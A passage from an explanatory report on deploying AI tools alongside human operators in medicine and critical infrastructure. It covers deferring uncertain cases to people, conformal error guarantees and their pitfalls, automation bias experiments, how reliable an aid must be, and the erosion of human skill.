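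Thirteen failures are too few to show that the method catches every failure. The published confidence interval for its sensitivity is 100% to 100% only because resampling 13 detected failures can never produce a miss. By the formula used earlier for error-free tests, the method could still miss about 21% of failures. Bennett and colleagues also tested it on 100 scans from 69 outside sites. With the same threshold, it caught all five failures, but its false alarm rate rose from 12% to 23%.

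## Passing uncertain cases to a person

The cancer centre that tested checks on its liver outlines could have asked staff to review the 59 or so scans that the best check flagged, and used the other outlines unchanged. Researchers call this deferral. The tool handles the cases it will probably get right and passes the rest to a person, so it can be reliable on part of a job even if nobody would trust it with the whole job.

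### Calibration

A tool is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right:

*P*(correct | stated confidence = *q*) = *q*, for every value of *q*.

Of all the answers it gives with 90% confidence, for example, 90% should be correct.

Calibration alone isn't enough to decide which cases a hospital should pass to a person. In a service where 9 women in 1,000 have cancer, a tool that gives every woman a 0.9% chance of cancer is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. A tool that is right 90% of the time when it states 99% confidence, and 70% of the time when it states 90%, is overconfident, but its more confident answers are still right more often. A hospital can pass on the less confident ones, provided it measures the real error rates on cases with known answers.

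### Fewer cases, fewer errors

*RetinaGuard* (2026), which describes a system for screening retinal images, uses two standard measures. Coverage is the share of cases the tool decides automatically, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. On a graph with coverage along the bottom and selective risk up the side, a useful tool's curve starts low, where it keeps only its most confident cases, and climbs to its overall error rate at 100% coverage. If the confidence scores were worthless, the line would be flat. With invented figures for 1,000 cases:

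| Share automated | Error rate among automated cases | Tool's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.5% | 4 |
| 90% | 2% | 18 |
| 100% | 5% | 50 |

The person's errors count too. If the tool keeps a share *a* of the cases, the overall error rate is

*a* × *e*(tool, kept cases) + (1 − *a*) × *e*(person, passed cases).

Suppose a rested reader makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases: 8 in the 800 that the tool finds easiest (1%) and 12 in the other 200 (6%). If the tool takes the 800 and makes 4 errors (0.5%), the total falls to 16. If it makes 12 errors (1.5%), the total rises to 24, even though 1.5% is lower than the reader's overall rate of 2%. People also make fewer errors on easy cases, so the tool's error rate has to be compared with the reader's rate on the same cases the tool keeps.

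### A confidence threshold

The simplest method is to automate every case above a chosen level of confidence. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (Radiological Society of North America, 2025) describes a Dutch test of this method by Sarah Verboom and colleagues on 41,469 past mammograms. They used half the data to set the thresholds and half to test them. The software gave each mammogram a probability of cancer and a separate measure of how uncertain that probability was. When the uncertainty was low enough, the software alone decided whether to recall the woman. Otherwise two radiologists read the mammogram.

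The software decided 38% of cases alone. For every 1,000 women, the strategy would have recalled 23.6 and found 6.6 cancers, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 for double reading. Among the cases it was certain about, the software found 85.4% of cancers and the two radiologists found 88.9%. In one of its confident errors, it would have cleared a 52-year-old woman with an in-situ cancer that one of her two radiologists had flagged.

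A tool can also display its uncertainty while the radiologist still reads every scan. In December 2026, Kim, Bahl and colleagues presented a system that sorts the software's predictions into reliable positives, reliable negatives and an uncertain zone, where radiologists should rely on their own judgement. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports average sensitivity of 95% with this guidance (93% in the article's summary line), 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. Specificity did not differ significantly.

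These are large gains, but the test was unlike ordinary screening. Without AI, only 66.4% of the women radiologists passed as healthy were free of cancer. In a screening service that figure is above 99%, so the test set must have contained far more cancers than radiologists normally see. Bahl also called for larger studies in more varied screening populations.

Language models can state how confident they are in an answer, but the limited evidence suggests that this stated confidence is a poor basis for a threshold. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) tested a system that either accepts a label or sends the case to a person, and found the model's own probability poorly suited to that choice. Combining the evidence with separate probability calculations did not make the predictions sharper but helped the system choose which cases to automate. The agent tests described earlier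 also showed that confidence can become better calibrated without becoming better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### A rule learned from past errors

A confidence threshold doesn't account for how well the person would do. If radiologists also struggle with the scans that the tool finds uncertain, passing those scans to them gains little. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduced CoDoC, a system that compares how well the tool and the person are likely to do. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the study in 2023.

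CoDoC leaves the diagnostic tool unchanged. It learns from past cases for which it has the tool's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. Suppose that a tool recalls women who score above some level and clears the rest. For a woman the tool would clear, asking a clinician helps if she has cancer and the clinician recalls her. It does harm if she is healthy and the clinician recalls her. The advantage of asking, at score *z*, is therefore

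*A*(*z*) = *λ* *f*(*z*, recall | cancer) − (1 − *λ*) *f*(*z*, recall | healthy),

where *f* measures how common that score and decision are among women with or without cancer, and *λ* sets the weight on sensitivity relative to specificity. CoDoC passes the case on when *A*(*z*) is positive. For women the tool would recall, it weighs the clinicians' decisions to clear in the same way.

Suppose the past cases include 100 women with cancer and 10,000 without, and that in one narrow band of low scores, clinicians recalled 4 women with cancer and 200 without. With *λ* = 0.5, the advantage is 0.5 × 0.04 − 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, so CoDoC passes that band to clinicians. If they had recalled only one woman with cancer, the advantage would be −0.005 and CoDoC would use the tool's result. Counts this small are unreliable, so CoDoC smooths them across neighbouring scores. Smoothing helped when there were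 few past cases, but with plenty of data, a simple search for the best thresholds did about as well.

The main test used the mammograms of 25,856 women at two English screening centres, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with one reader, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
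| CoDoC with two readers, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The result in the last row is the most impressive, because CoDoC did at least as well as double reading on both measures while human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The result with one reader is less convincing. Dvijotham and colleagues describe it as more accurate than double reading with 15% of one reader's workload, but its sensitivity was 3.2 percentage points lower, which means it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. The study's non-inferiority margin of 5 points would allow about 21 more missed cancers.

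CoDoC also worked with another developer's AI at a US hospital. It matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%, raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% and cut readings by 53%. However, the test data contained only about 30 cancers, so one more missed cancer would lower the sensitivity by more than 3 percentage points.

In Dhaka, the team tested CoDoC with five commercial tools that use chest X-rays to decide who needs a laboratory test for tuberculosis. CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of the tools but did not improve the two strongest. The team then fitted a much more flexible rule directly to the test data, which would normally exaggerate its performance, and still found almost no gain for those two. Radiologists could apparently improve on them in hardly any range of scores. A hospital with past scores, decisions and diagnoses can run the same check before it pays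 for a deferral system.

*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) helps explain this pattern. It found that software that clears or recalls only the most obvious cases can help radiologists even if it is no better than they are overall. When the software is much better than the radiologists, the two together can still beat the radiologists alone, but may not beat the software alone.

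### A threshold with a statistical guarantee

Conformal methods derive the threshold from a chosen error limit. Suppose a screening service has the software's scores for 199 women known to have cancer, none of whom were in the training data. The service then clears a woman only if her score is below the tenth-lowest of these.

If a new woman with cancer comes from the same population as the 199, her score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined order. The software wrongly clears her only if her score is among the lowest ten, so the chance is at most 10/200, or 5%. This limit holds however the software works, even if its scores are not calibrated.

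For *n* known cancers and an error limit *α*, the general rule in Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, takes the *k*th-highest cancer score as the threshold, where

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With *n* = 199 and *α* = 0.05, *k* is 190, and the 190th-highest of 199 scores is the tenth-lowest. If *k* is larger than *n*, the service has too few cancers to clear anyone. A 5% limit needs at least 19 known cancers, a 1% limit needs 99, and a 0.1% limit needs 999. At 9 cancers per 1,000 women, finding 999 would take about 111,000 mammograms.

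The 5% miss rate is an average over all the sets of 199 cancers the service might have collected. For any one set, the true rate will usually be between about 2.5% and 8.5%. To be 95% sure of missing no more than 5% of cancers, the service would have to set its threshold at the fifth-lowest score instead of the tenth-lowest.

The guarantee also doesn't cover how much work the tool saves. Better software clears more healthy women at the same 5% limit. Software that assigned scores at random would meet the limit too, but it would clear only about 5% of them.

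Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, tried to increase that share by including the threshold in training. They recalculated the threshold at the start of each pass through the data and penalised the network for any cancer that scored below it or only slightly above it. They then chose a final threshold that aimed to send 98% of cancers to radiologists. On Canadian screening data, the software cleared 19.74% of women. With 99% confidence, at most 0.70% of the cleared women had cancer, which is the bound that one cancer found among about 947 cleared women would give. Ordinary training did not meet the target.

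On a second collection, from the United States and Australia, the new method cleared 14.31% of women, compared with 7.04% for ordinary training, even though it was slightly worse overall at ranking cancers above healthy cases. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much work a tool can safely take over. The results are fragile because the Canadian threshold was based on only about 30 cancers.

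How strict a guarantee is depends on the error limit it uses. The Swedish trial's figures imply about 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, so wrongly clearing 5% of those cancers would miss 0.34 per 1,000. If radiologists would otherwise have found them all, this would use up nearly all of the trial's margin of 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000.

### When the guarantee fails

Some conformal methods don't guarantee a low error rate among the automated cases. An ordinary one gives a set of possible answers for each case, such as "cancer", "no cancer" or both, and guarantees that the set contains the truth in, say, 90% of cases. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, point out that a tool could meet this guarantee by giving both answers in 90% of cases and one wrong answer in the other 10%. If the tool automated only the cases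 with a single answer, every automated decision would then be wrong. Researchers can avoid this by controlling the error rate among the automated cases directly, as *Act or Defer*, a method for medical foundation models, does.

A guarantee over all patients can also hide errors among the few who are ill. Li, Liu and colleagues studied 123 lung cancer patients, 28 of whom died within two years. They adjusted one model's scores to the death rate in this group and used a single threshold for everyone. The share of patients needing human review fell from 100% to 42.5%, but the rule skipped review for 39% of the patients who died. Overall coverage fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%, because most patients survived and their scores largely determined the threshold.

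If a share *π* of patients have the condition, an overall guarantee of 1 − *α* ensures coverage of only 1 − *α*/*π* among them. Here that is 1 − 0.10/0.228, or 56%. In breast screening, where fewer than 1% of women have cancer, the same guarantee ensures no coverage among the women with cancer. A separate threshold based on the patients who died released only 1.7% of those patients, but sent 95.6% of all patients to review. A 10% limit needs at least nine deaths in the calibration group, which contained about seven on average.

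The rule based on 199 cancers avoids this problem because it doesn't use healthy women's scores. It can still fail if cancers start to score differently. If a new scanner lowers the scores so that 15% of cancers fall below the old threshold, the software will miss those cancers. The conformal method would not reveal this, although a detector for unfamiliar inputs might. Mehrtens and colleagues saw such a failure when they calibrated a tool on tissue slides from three clinics and used it on slides from two others. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the guarantee.

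An error limit can hold overall but fail for a subgroup, even when the population stays the same. Suppose 20 of the 199 cancers were in younger women with dense breasts, and these 20 had the lowest scores. The software would then clear about half of the cancers in that group and almost none in anyone else, while still meeting the 5% limit. In Mehrtens and colleagues' tests on skin images, coverage was higher than guaranteed for ordinary moles and lower than guaranteed for melanomas.

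*Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) addresses this by controlling the risk within each group. This requires more data, since every group would need at least 19 known cancers for a 5% limit. Mehrtens and colleagues ask whether a hospital with that much data should use it to improve the classifier instead.

The calibration labels also have to be right. Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues applied a related method to head CT scans in *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*. They required at least 90% of the scans the software called abnormal to be abnormal, and 95% of those it called normal to be normal. The software passed 14% of scans to a person and made 8 false alarms. When it had to decide every scan and meet the same standard for normal ones, it made 233.

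The calibration labels came from routine radiology reports. The guarantee for normal scans failed on 827 scans that a senior neuroradiologist had carefully labelled. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute the failure to abnormalities that the routine reports had missed, which led the method to count those scans as normal. A hospital that calibrates software on its tired readers' reports would have the same problem.

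### Warnings that leave time to act

Unlike an uncertain mammogram, an overloaded power line can't wait until someone is free to deal with it. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues describe a power-grid assistant, proposed by Marot and colleagues, that alerts the operator in advance when its confidence in its own actions is low, so that the operator is involved before the last moment.

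The warning has to come early enough for the operator to understand the problem, choose a response and carry it out. Suppose an engineer needs 3 minutes to understand a developing overload and 5 to test a response in a simulator, and a power station then needs 10 minutes to change its output. A warning 20 minutes ahead leaves 2 minutes to spare, but one 15 minutes ahead is too late, even if it is just as accurate. As with the nuclear crews described earlier, how often people fail depends heavily on the time they have.

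Earlier warnings depend on longer forecasts, so more of them will be false. A grid operator may reasonably accept this if a false warning takes a few minutes' attention and a late one could lead to a blackout. The confidence threshold should also reflect how much time is left to step in. An assistant that is 95% confident might continue alone if the engineer could still step in half an hour later, but should hand over now if this is the engineer's last chance to act. Leyli-abadi and colleagues do not report how often Marot's warnings arrive in time.

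They also describe GridOptions, which they call the first AI-based decision support tool in a transmission operator's control room. It shows engineers evidence for and against several possible actions. Because the engineers weigh the options throughout, they should need less time to catch up when the tool has no good answer.

### The cases left to people

The main objection to deferral is that it leaves people with only the hard cases, where problems may be more common, and takes away the routine work that kept them in practice. If so, a service can't assume they will perform as they did before.

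The cases passed to a person can contain problems at about the same rate as the rest. In the Dutch mammography test, the uncertain cases contained 8.6 cancers per 1,000 and the certain ones 9.8, a difference well within the margin of error. The rates were similar because the software handled clear cancers as well as clear negatives. A tool that only cleared healthy women would leave radiologists with a higher rate. If it cleared 70% of women and missed no cancers, the rate among the rest would rise from 9 to 30 per 1,000. Radiologists who found cancer more often might look harder, or they might call back more healthy women.

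A more serious concern is that passing on uncertain cases, though sensible, leaves the person with a higher share of difficult ones. The Dutch software's AUROC was 0.96 on the cases it kept and 0.87 on those it passed on. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to be in the second group. In the English data, CoDoC passed on more women over 70, for whom the AI raised more false alarms than the reader did, although CoDoC was not given the women's ages.

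Neither study can show how well radiologists would read only the uncertain cases, because both used decisions that radiologists had made while reading the full mix. In the earlier example, automation reduced errors from 20 to 16 on the assumption that the reader would still get 6% of the 200 hard cases wrong. If that rate rose to 8%, the reader would make 16 errors instead of 12, and the total would return to 20. A trial that measures the whole service, as the Swedish one did, includes any such effect.

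The time saved may also be smaller than the number of automated cases suggests. If an easy case takes 30 seconds and a hard one two minutes, automating the easy 80% of cases saves only half the reading time. Readers who see only hard cases, one after another, may also tire sooner than the screening studies would predict, because readers in those studies had easy cases too.

Readers' practice is easier to protect. An English reader who reads 5,000 women's mammograms a year, the required minimum, would read about 3,100 if software took 38% of them, and about 1,700 at CoDoC's reduction of two thirds. A service could employ fewer readers to keep each one above the minimum, but the readers would still see few ordinary mammograms. It could also send them a random sample of the cases the software would have decided alone. With a 10% sample, the reader in the example would see 80 easy cases alongside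 the 200 hard ones. The service could then keep comparing the reader with the software on the same easy cases, which it can't do once the software decides them all.

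## How people perform when they work with the tool

Under deferral, the tool and the person decide different cases. In many services, the operator instead sees the tool's output and then decides every case. A problem then has to get past two checks instead of one. As with the backups described earlier, how much this improves safety depends on how often the tool and the operator miss the same problems.

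### Two checks on the same case

Some researchers have judged AI models unsafe for laboratory work because the models identified no more than 70% of hazards. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) defends such tools by calculating how they would perform alongside a person. A safety officer who finds 80% of hazards alone would find 94% with the tool if their errors are independent, because both would miss only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%.

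When their errors are correlated, both miss more. If *p* is the person's miss rate, *t* is the tool's and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors,

*P*(both miss) = *pt* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*t*(1 − *t*)).

If the tool's errors and the safety officer's errors have a correlation of 0.3, both miss about 11.5% of hazards (0.06 + 0.3 × 0.183), nearly twice the figure for independent errors. The officer then misses 38% of the hazards that the tool misses, instead of 20%.

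Whether a tool makes up for tiredness can also depend on the correlation between the worker's misses and the tool's. Radpour calculates that a night-shift worker who finds only 50% of hazards would find 85% with the tool, more than the 80% that a fresher colleague finds alone. With a correlation of 0.3, the tired worker and the tool would find only 78%. These calculations assume that somebody acts whenever either the worker or the tool raises an alarm, so false alarms add up too, as they do when a tool combines several detectors.

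The formula applies when the person works without seeing the tool's answer, as the radiologists did in ScreenTrustCAD. A person who sees the answer is no longer an independent check. Someone who accepts every "no hazard" from the tool misses 30% of hazards and would have done better alone. A person who acts on everything the tool flags must still catch at least a third of the hazards it misses to match the 80% they would catch alone (0.7 + 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.8). Experiments suggest that Radpour is too optimistic in expecting the person's and the tool's errors to remain largely uncorrelated when the tool only advises, though Radpour accepts that uncritical deference is dangerous.

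### Nurses with good and bad predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, published a large experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, which they also describe in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases. They always saw the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results, and they worked under four conditions: without AI, with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, and with both.

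Participants rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. Good performance meant rating concern high for emergencies and low for other patients. Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

These percentages are relative to how well participants told emergencies from other cases without AI. Suppose that, without AI, they would have rated their worry at an average of 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% decline removes it, and a 120% decline leaves participants slightly more worried about the other patients than about the emergencies.

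The algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses handled easily without it. When participants saw a misleading prediction on one of these cases, they consistently got it wrong too. They therefore failed to cover for the algorithm, although in principle each could have covered for the other. Morey and colleagues found that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones, and don't attribute the errors to laziness or a conscious decision to leave the work to the AI.

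Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, and annotations alone had an effect similar to that of predictions, but weaker. Rayo thinks the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else on the screen, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

Most participants were undergraduates, so the experiment is weak evidence about experienced nurses. The participants also couldn't examine the patient or ask a colleague. The largest effects come from the best and worst predictions, so they don't show what would happen on an average shift, which depends on how often the tool is badly wrong.

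Morey and colleagues argue that developers should test people and tools together and report the results separately for cases where the tool does well, moderately and badly. They call their method Joint Activity Testing. A plant could apply it to the alarm tool by choosing pump failures in which the tool ranks the crucial alarm 1st, 30th and 140th. Engineers would diagnose some failures with the ranked list and others with the ordinary one. With invented results:

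| Rank the tool gives the crucial alarm | Share of real failures | Correct diagnoses without tool | Correct diagnoses with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 95% | 90% | 98% |
| 30th | 4% | 90% | 85% |
| 140th | 1% | 90% | 40% |
| All failures | 100% | 90% | 97% |

The engineers do better overall with the tool, but in one failure in a hundred they do far worse. The plant has to find out whether those failures are also the most dangerous.

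Even its developers, who have an interest in its adoption, admit that this kind of testing is slow and expensive. Asking operators whether the tool helps is cheaper, but their impressions can be badly wrong. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 study in which software developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time but believed they had been 20% faster.

### Missing what the tool misses and following it when it is wrong

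Automation bias can lead to errors of omission or commission. An operator makes an error of omission by failing to act because the tool raised no alarm, and an error of commission by following wrong advice despite evidence against it. An engineer who never looks at the 140th alarm makes an error of omission. One who isolates a healthy pump because the tool put the pump's alarm first, even though the flow meter shows the pump is working, makes an error of commission.

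Tests in medicine have found effects in the same direction as the nurse experiment, though usually smaller. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews this evidence for people who assess nuclear safety. In a randomised study of clinicians in 13 US states, accurate AI raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. In another experiment, trainee doctors' accuracy at reading heart traces fell from 57% to 48% when researchers deliberately made the software wrong.

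A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, cited in *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026), found a much larger effect. The share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the software's suggestion was wrong.

Researchers disagree about how far experience protects people from errors when they work with AI. Stein concludes from systematic reviews that experts are less vulnerable than novices but still make both kinds of error. Morey and colleagues say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. Hospitals can test their senior staff, and would be unwise to assume that experience protects them.

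Intending not to act on a false alert doesn't protect people much either. Stein describes pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but who did so in a cockpit simulator.

Training and culture can make the problem worse. In 2003, Patriot missile crews in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people, after the system classified the aircraft as threats. A later analysis attributed the shootdowns to unwarranted trust in those classifications and to training that did not stress checking them independently.

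Reviewing a nuclear plant's safety case takes months, so reviewers have time to check an AI summary against the evidence. Stein worries that they will gradually stop checking. If a tool is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who checks its output will usually find nothing wrong and may conclude that checking is a waste of time. Stein acknowledges there is little direct evidence yet, because regulators have only begun to use AI in this way.

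### How reliable an aid has to be

In 2007, the human-factors researchers Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled results from 20 earlier studies and concluded that people do worse with an aid than with none if the aid is less than about 70% reliable. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at around 75% and notes that people may keep depending on a less reliable aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

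The newer results are roughly compatible with this. If every prediction were either as helpful or as harmful as the AI in Stein's randomised study, clinicians would perform as well with the AI as without it when 72% to 80% of predictions were helpful. The same calculation using the extremes of the nurse experiment gives about 59% to 69%. These estimates are crude because real predictions vary more in how much they help or harm, and the two experiments measured different things.

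No single threshold applies to every job. An aid that is right 75% of the time may help a beginner who is right 55% of the time, but it adds little for an expert who is right 95% of the time. Overall reliability is also misleading when problems are rare, as in breast screening. The 70% figure is most useful as a warning for tasks where problems are common and the operator is about as skilled as those in the original experiments.

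Above the threshold, the more common failure in laboratory tests is using the aid too little. Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, had people decide whether a signal was present, either alone or with an aid that was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The 60% aid did not improve their performance, and the 85% and 96% aids improved it much less than they could have. People used the 60% aid almost as well as possible but used the 96% aid very inefficiently.

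Signal detection theory explains why. If a person and an aid make independent errors, the best possible combination has

*d′*(combined) = √(*d′*(person)² + *d′*(aid)²),

where *d′* is, as before, the ability to tell problems from ordinary cases. Take a person who is right 75% of the time alone, in a task where half the cases contain a problem, and an aid that shows how strong its evidence is:

| Aid's reliability | Best possible accuracy together | Cost of ignoring the aid |
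|---|---|---|
| 60% | 76% | 1 point |
| 85% | 89% | 14 points |
| 96% | 97% | 22 points |

People who tend to disregard aids look efficient when the aid is poor, because ignoring it barely hurts their performance, but the same habit hurts their performance a lot when the aid is good.

Someone can underuse a good tool and still accept many of its errors, so this need not contradict the nurse experiment, in which people trusted the AI too much. Suppose the same person has a 96% reliable aid that gives only yes or no, and follows it in half of their disagreements, chosen at random. They will be right 85.5% of the time, compared with 96% if they always followed it. They will also have switched from a right answer to a wrong one in half the cases where they were right and the aid was wrong. More trust would fix the underuse but not the accepted errors, and less trust would do the reverse. To reduce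 both, the person has to recognise when the aid is wrong.

### When the automation stops

An operator may also have to take over a task after the automation fails completely. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments examined how well operators do this at different degrees of automation. The degree is higher when a system handles later stages of a task or has more authority within a stage. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated a correlation between the ranks, on a scale from −1 to 1.

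Performance tended to be better with more automation while the system worked (a correlation of 0.51, from 16 experiments) and worse when operators had to take over (−0.34, from nine). Operators of more automated systems also tended to understand the situation less well. The pattern appeared much stronger in experiments that compared a system that only analysed information with one that also chose what to do. In those experiments, the correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for taking over.

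The −0.90 figure would be a strong argument for limiting the alarm tool to ranking and not letting it recommend which pump to isolate. It would also support using the stages in Parasuraman and colleagues' model to predict how operators perform, though Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the stages predict this in complex systems. However, the figure is fragile because only two of the six experiments behind it measured how well people took over.

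The experiments covered process control, aviation and other fields, but the participants were students in all except four. The breakdown the experiments tested was also complete and obvious, as when an engineer loses the ranked list. The results don't show how much the degree of automation matters when the list has the wrong alarm at the top and the engineer may not know that anything has failed.

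In older experiments run over about five years at the University of Illinois, people who passively monitored a system were generally slower to notice and recover from a failure than people who were controlling it. Some other experiments from the period favoured automatic control. Studies of staff in working control rooms would be more informative than either set of experiments.

### Better than the person, or better than both

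*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results are given in Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations so that researchers can compare studies with different scales.

| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
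|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The first row is the most relevant to a service that wants to match its human operators. On average, people did considerably better with AI than without it. The second row matters if the service could let the AI decide alone, because adding a person to the AI usually made the results worse.

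Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the difference. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

The type of task also mattered. On decisions, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, combinations did worse than the better partner (−0.27). Most AI decision support falls into this category. On creative tasks such as writing, the average was positive (0.19), but it came from only 34 effect sizes and was not statistically significant.

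These averages may not apply directly to a hospital. Some experiments tested doctors, but others used students or online workers with no training in the task, and the results varied greatly. Choosing the better of two measured scores also tends to set the bar slightly too high, because the higher score is probably partly due to luck. If both true accuracies are 75% and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, the higher score will average 76.7%. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists supported by AI did at least as well as ordinary double reading, though the trial did not test the software alone.

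Later studies mostly fit the same pattern. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which access to a language model did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. It also cites research in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and gained nothing from them on average. However, Radpour cites a clinical study in which decision support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. That is an improvement on doctors working alone, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that a person and a tool together do worse than the better of the two alone.

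The experiments ended in mid-2023, and AI models have improved greatly since. As they outperform people at more tasks, adding a person will probably lower the score in more cases. A service may still want a person to decide, for legal reasons or to handle unfamiliar inputs. It should then measure whether that person catches enough of the tool's errors to make up for the correct answers they overrule.

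### Losing the skill to check

People can catch a tool's errors only if they can still do the work themselves. The best-known evidence that they may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at several centres who had each performed more than 2,000 procedures and had begun to use AI for some colonoscopies. In colonoscopies without AI, the share of patients in whom they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% before they started using AI to 22.4% afterwards.

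That is a relative fall of 21%, but AI may not have caused it. The study was an observational before-and-after comparison, and the patients or the doctors' workload might have changed at the same time. The paper also carries a correction that restores a variable missing from the analysis, and Bauer reports that other researchers have published letters disputing that AI caused the fall. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, then tested them all unaided, would be much stronger evidence.

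Studies of learners offer some support for the idea that relying on AI erodes skill. Singh and colleagues cite research on high school students who solved more problems with an unrestricted AI tutor but, after losing access to it, scored below classmates who had never had it. Programmers who relied on AI to learn a new software library gained little speed on average and were worse afterwards at reading and debugging code. But failing to acquire a skill is different from losing one, and experienced radiologists may respond differently.

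Singh and colleagues built a mathematical model of how a firm might preserve its workers' skill. It applies to workers who are less capable than the AI when the AI is working. In each period, a worker's unaided skill *s* changes by

(1 − *π*)[*h*(*φπ* + *γ*) − *γ*](*α* − *s*),

where *α* is the AI's capability, *π* is the probability that it fails, *h* is how far the firm keeps the worker involved, from 0 to 1, *φ* is the rate of learning and *γ* is the rate at which disused skill erodes. Skill stays constant when the square bracket equals zero, which requires

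*h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*).

As the AI fails less often, *π* falls and the required involvement rises. Workers in the model learn from the AI's failures, so a more reliable tool gives them fewer chances to practise. Bauer applies the formula to radiology with *φ* = 0.40, *γ* = 0.45 and a failure rate of 10%, and concludes that radiologists would have to stay fully involved in 92% of cases. With the same values for *φ* and *γ*, that share is 79% if the tool fails 30% of the time and 99% if it fails 1% of the time.

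In the version of the model where workers can't change jobs, a more reliable AI makes the human fallback less valuable, so the firm involves its workers less just when they need more practice. Competition for staff can change this, because workers prefer jobs that build their skills. But firms may then put the most effort into workers who are already highly skilled.

The 92% figure is no basis for a staffing plan. Bauer did not estimate the learning and erosion rates from data on radiologists' skills over time, and set the erosion rate high partly because of the disputed colonoscopy study. The result also depends on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking correct answers. If they learn half as much from a correct answer as from a failure, the requirement drops from 92% to 67%.

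The model also covers only obvious failures, in which the AI stops and the worker takes over, and not confident wrong answers that nobody notices. Involvement can mean close review as well as unaided work, so the formula doesn't show how many cases a radiologist must read with the software turned off. The more modest conclusion, that a service can't count on the tool's rare failures to keep its staff in practice, is still plausible.

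### What the remedies achieve

Explaining the tool's answers is a popular remedy, but the evidence for it is poor. Annotations made little difference to the nurses. In the randomised study that Stein cites, biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 percentage points with explanations and 11.3 without, but the difference was not statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor stated confidence significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. A better display might still help, but a hospital should ask how it performed in testing before paying for it.

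Another approach is to have operators commit to a judgement before they see the tool's. This keeps their first answer independent, but they can still change it. Stein reports that in controlled studies of clinical decision support, clinicians who had already answered switched from a right answer to a wrong one at rates of 6% to 11% after seeing the advice. Judging first therefore doesn't remove automation bias.

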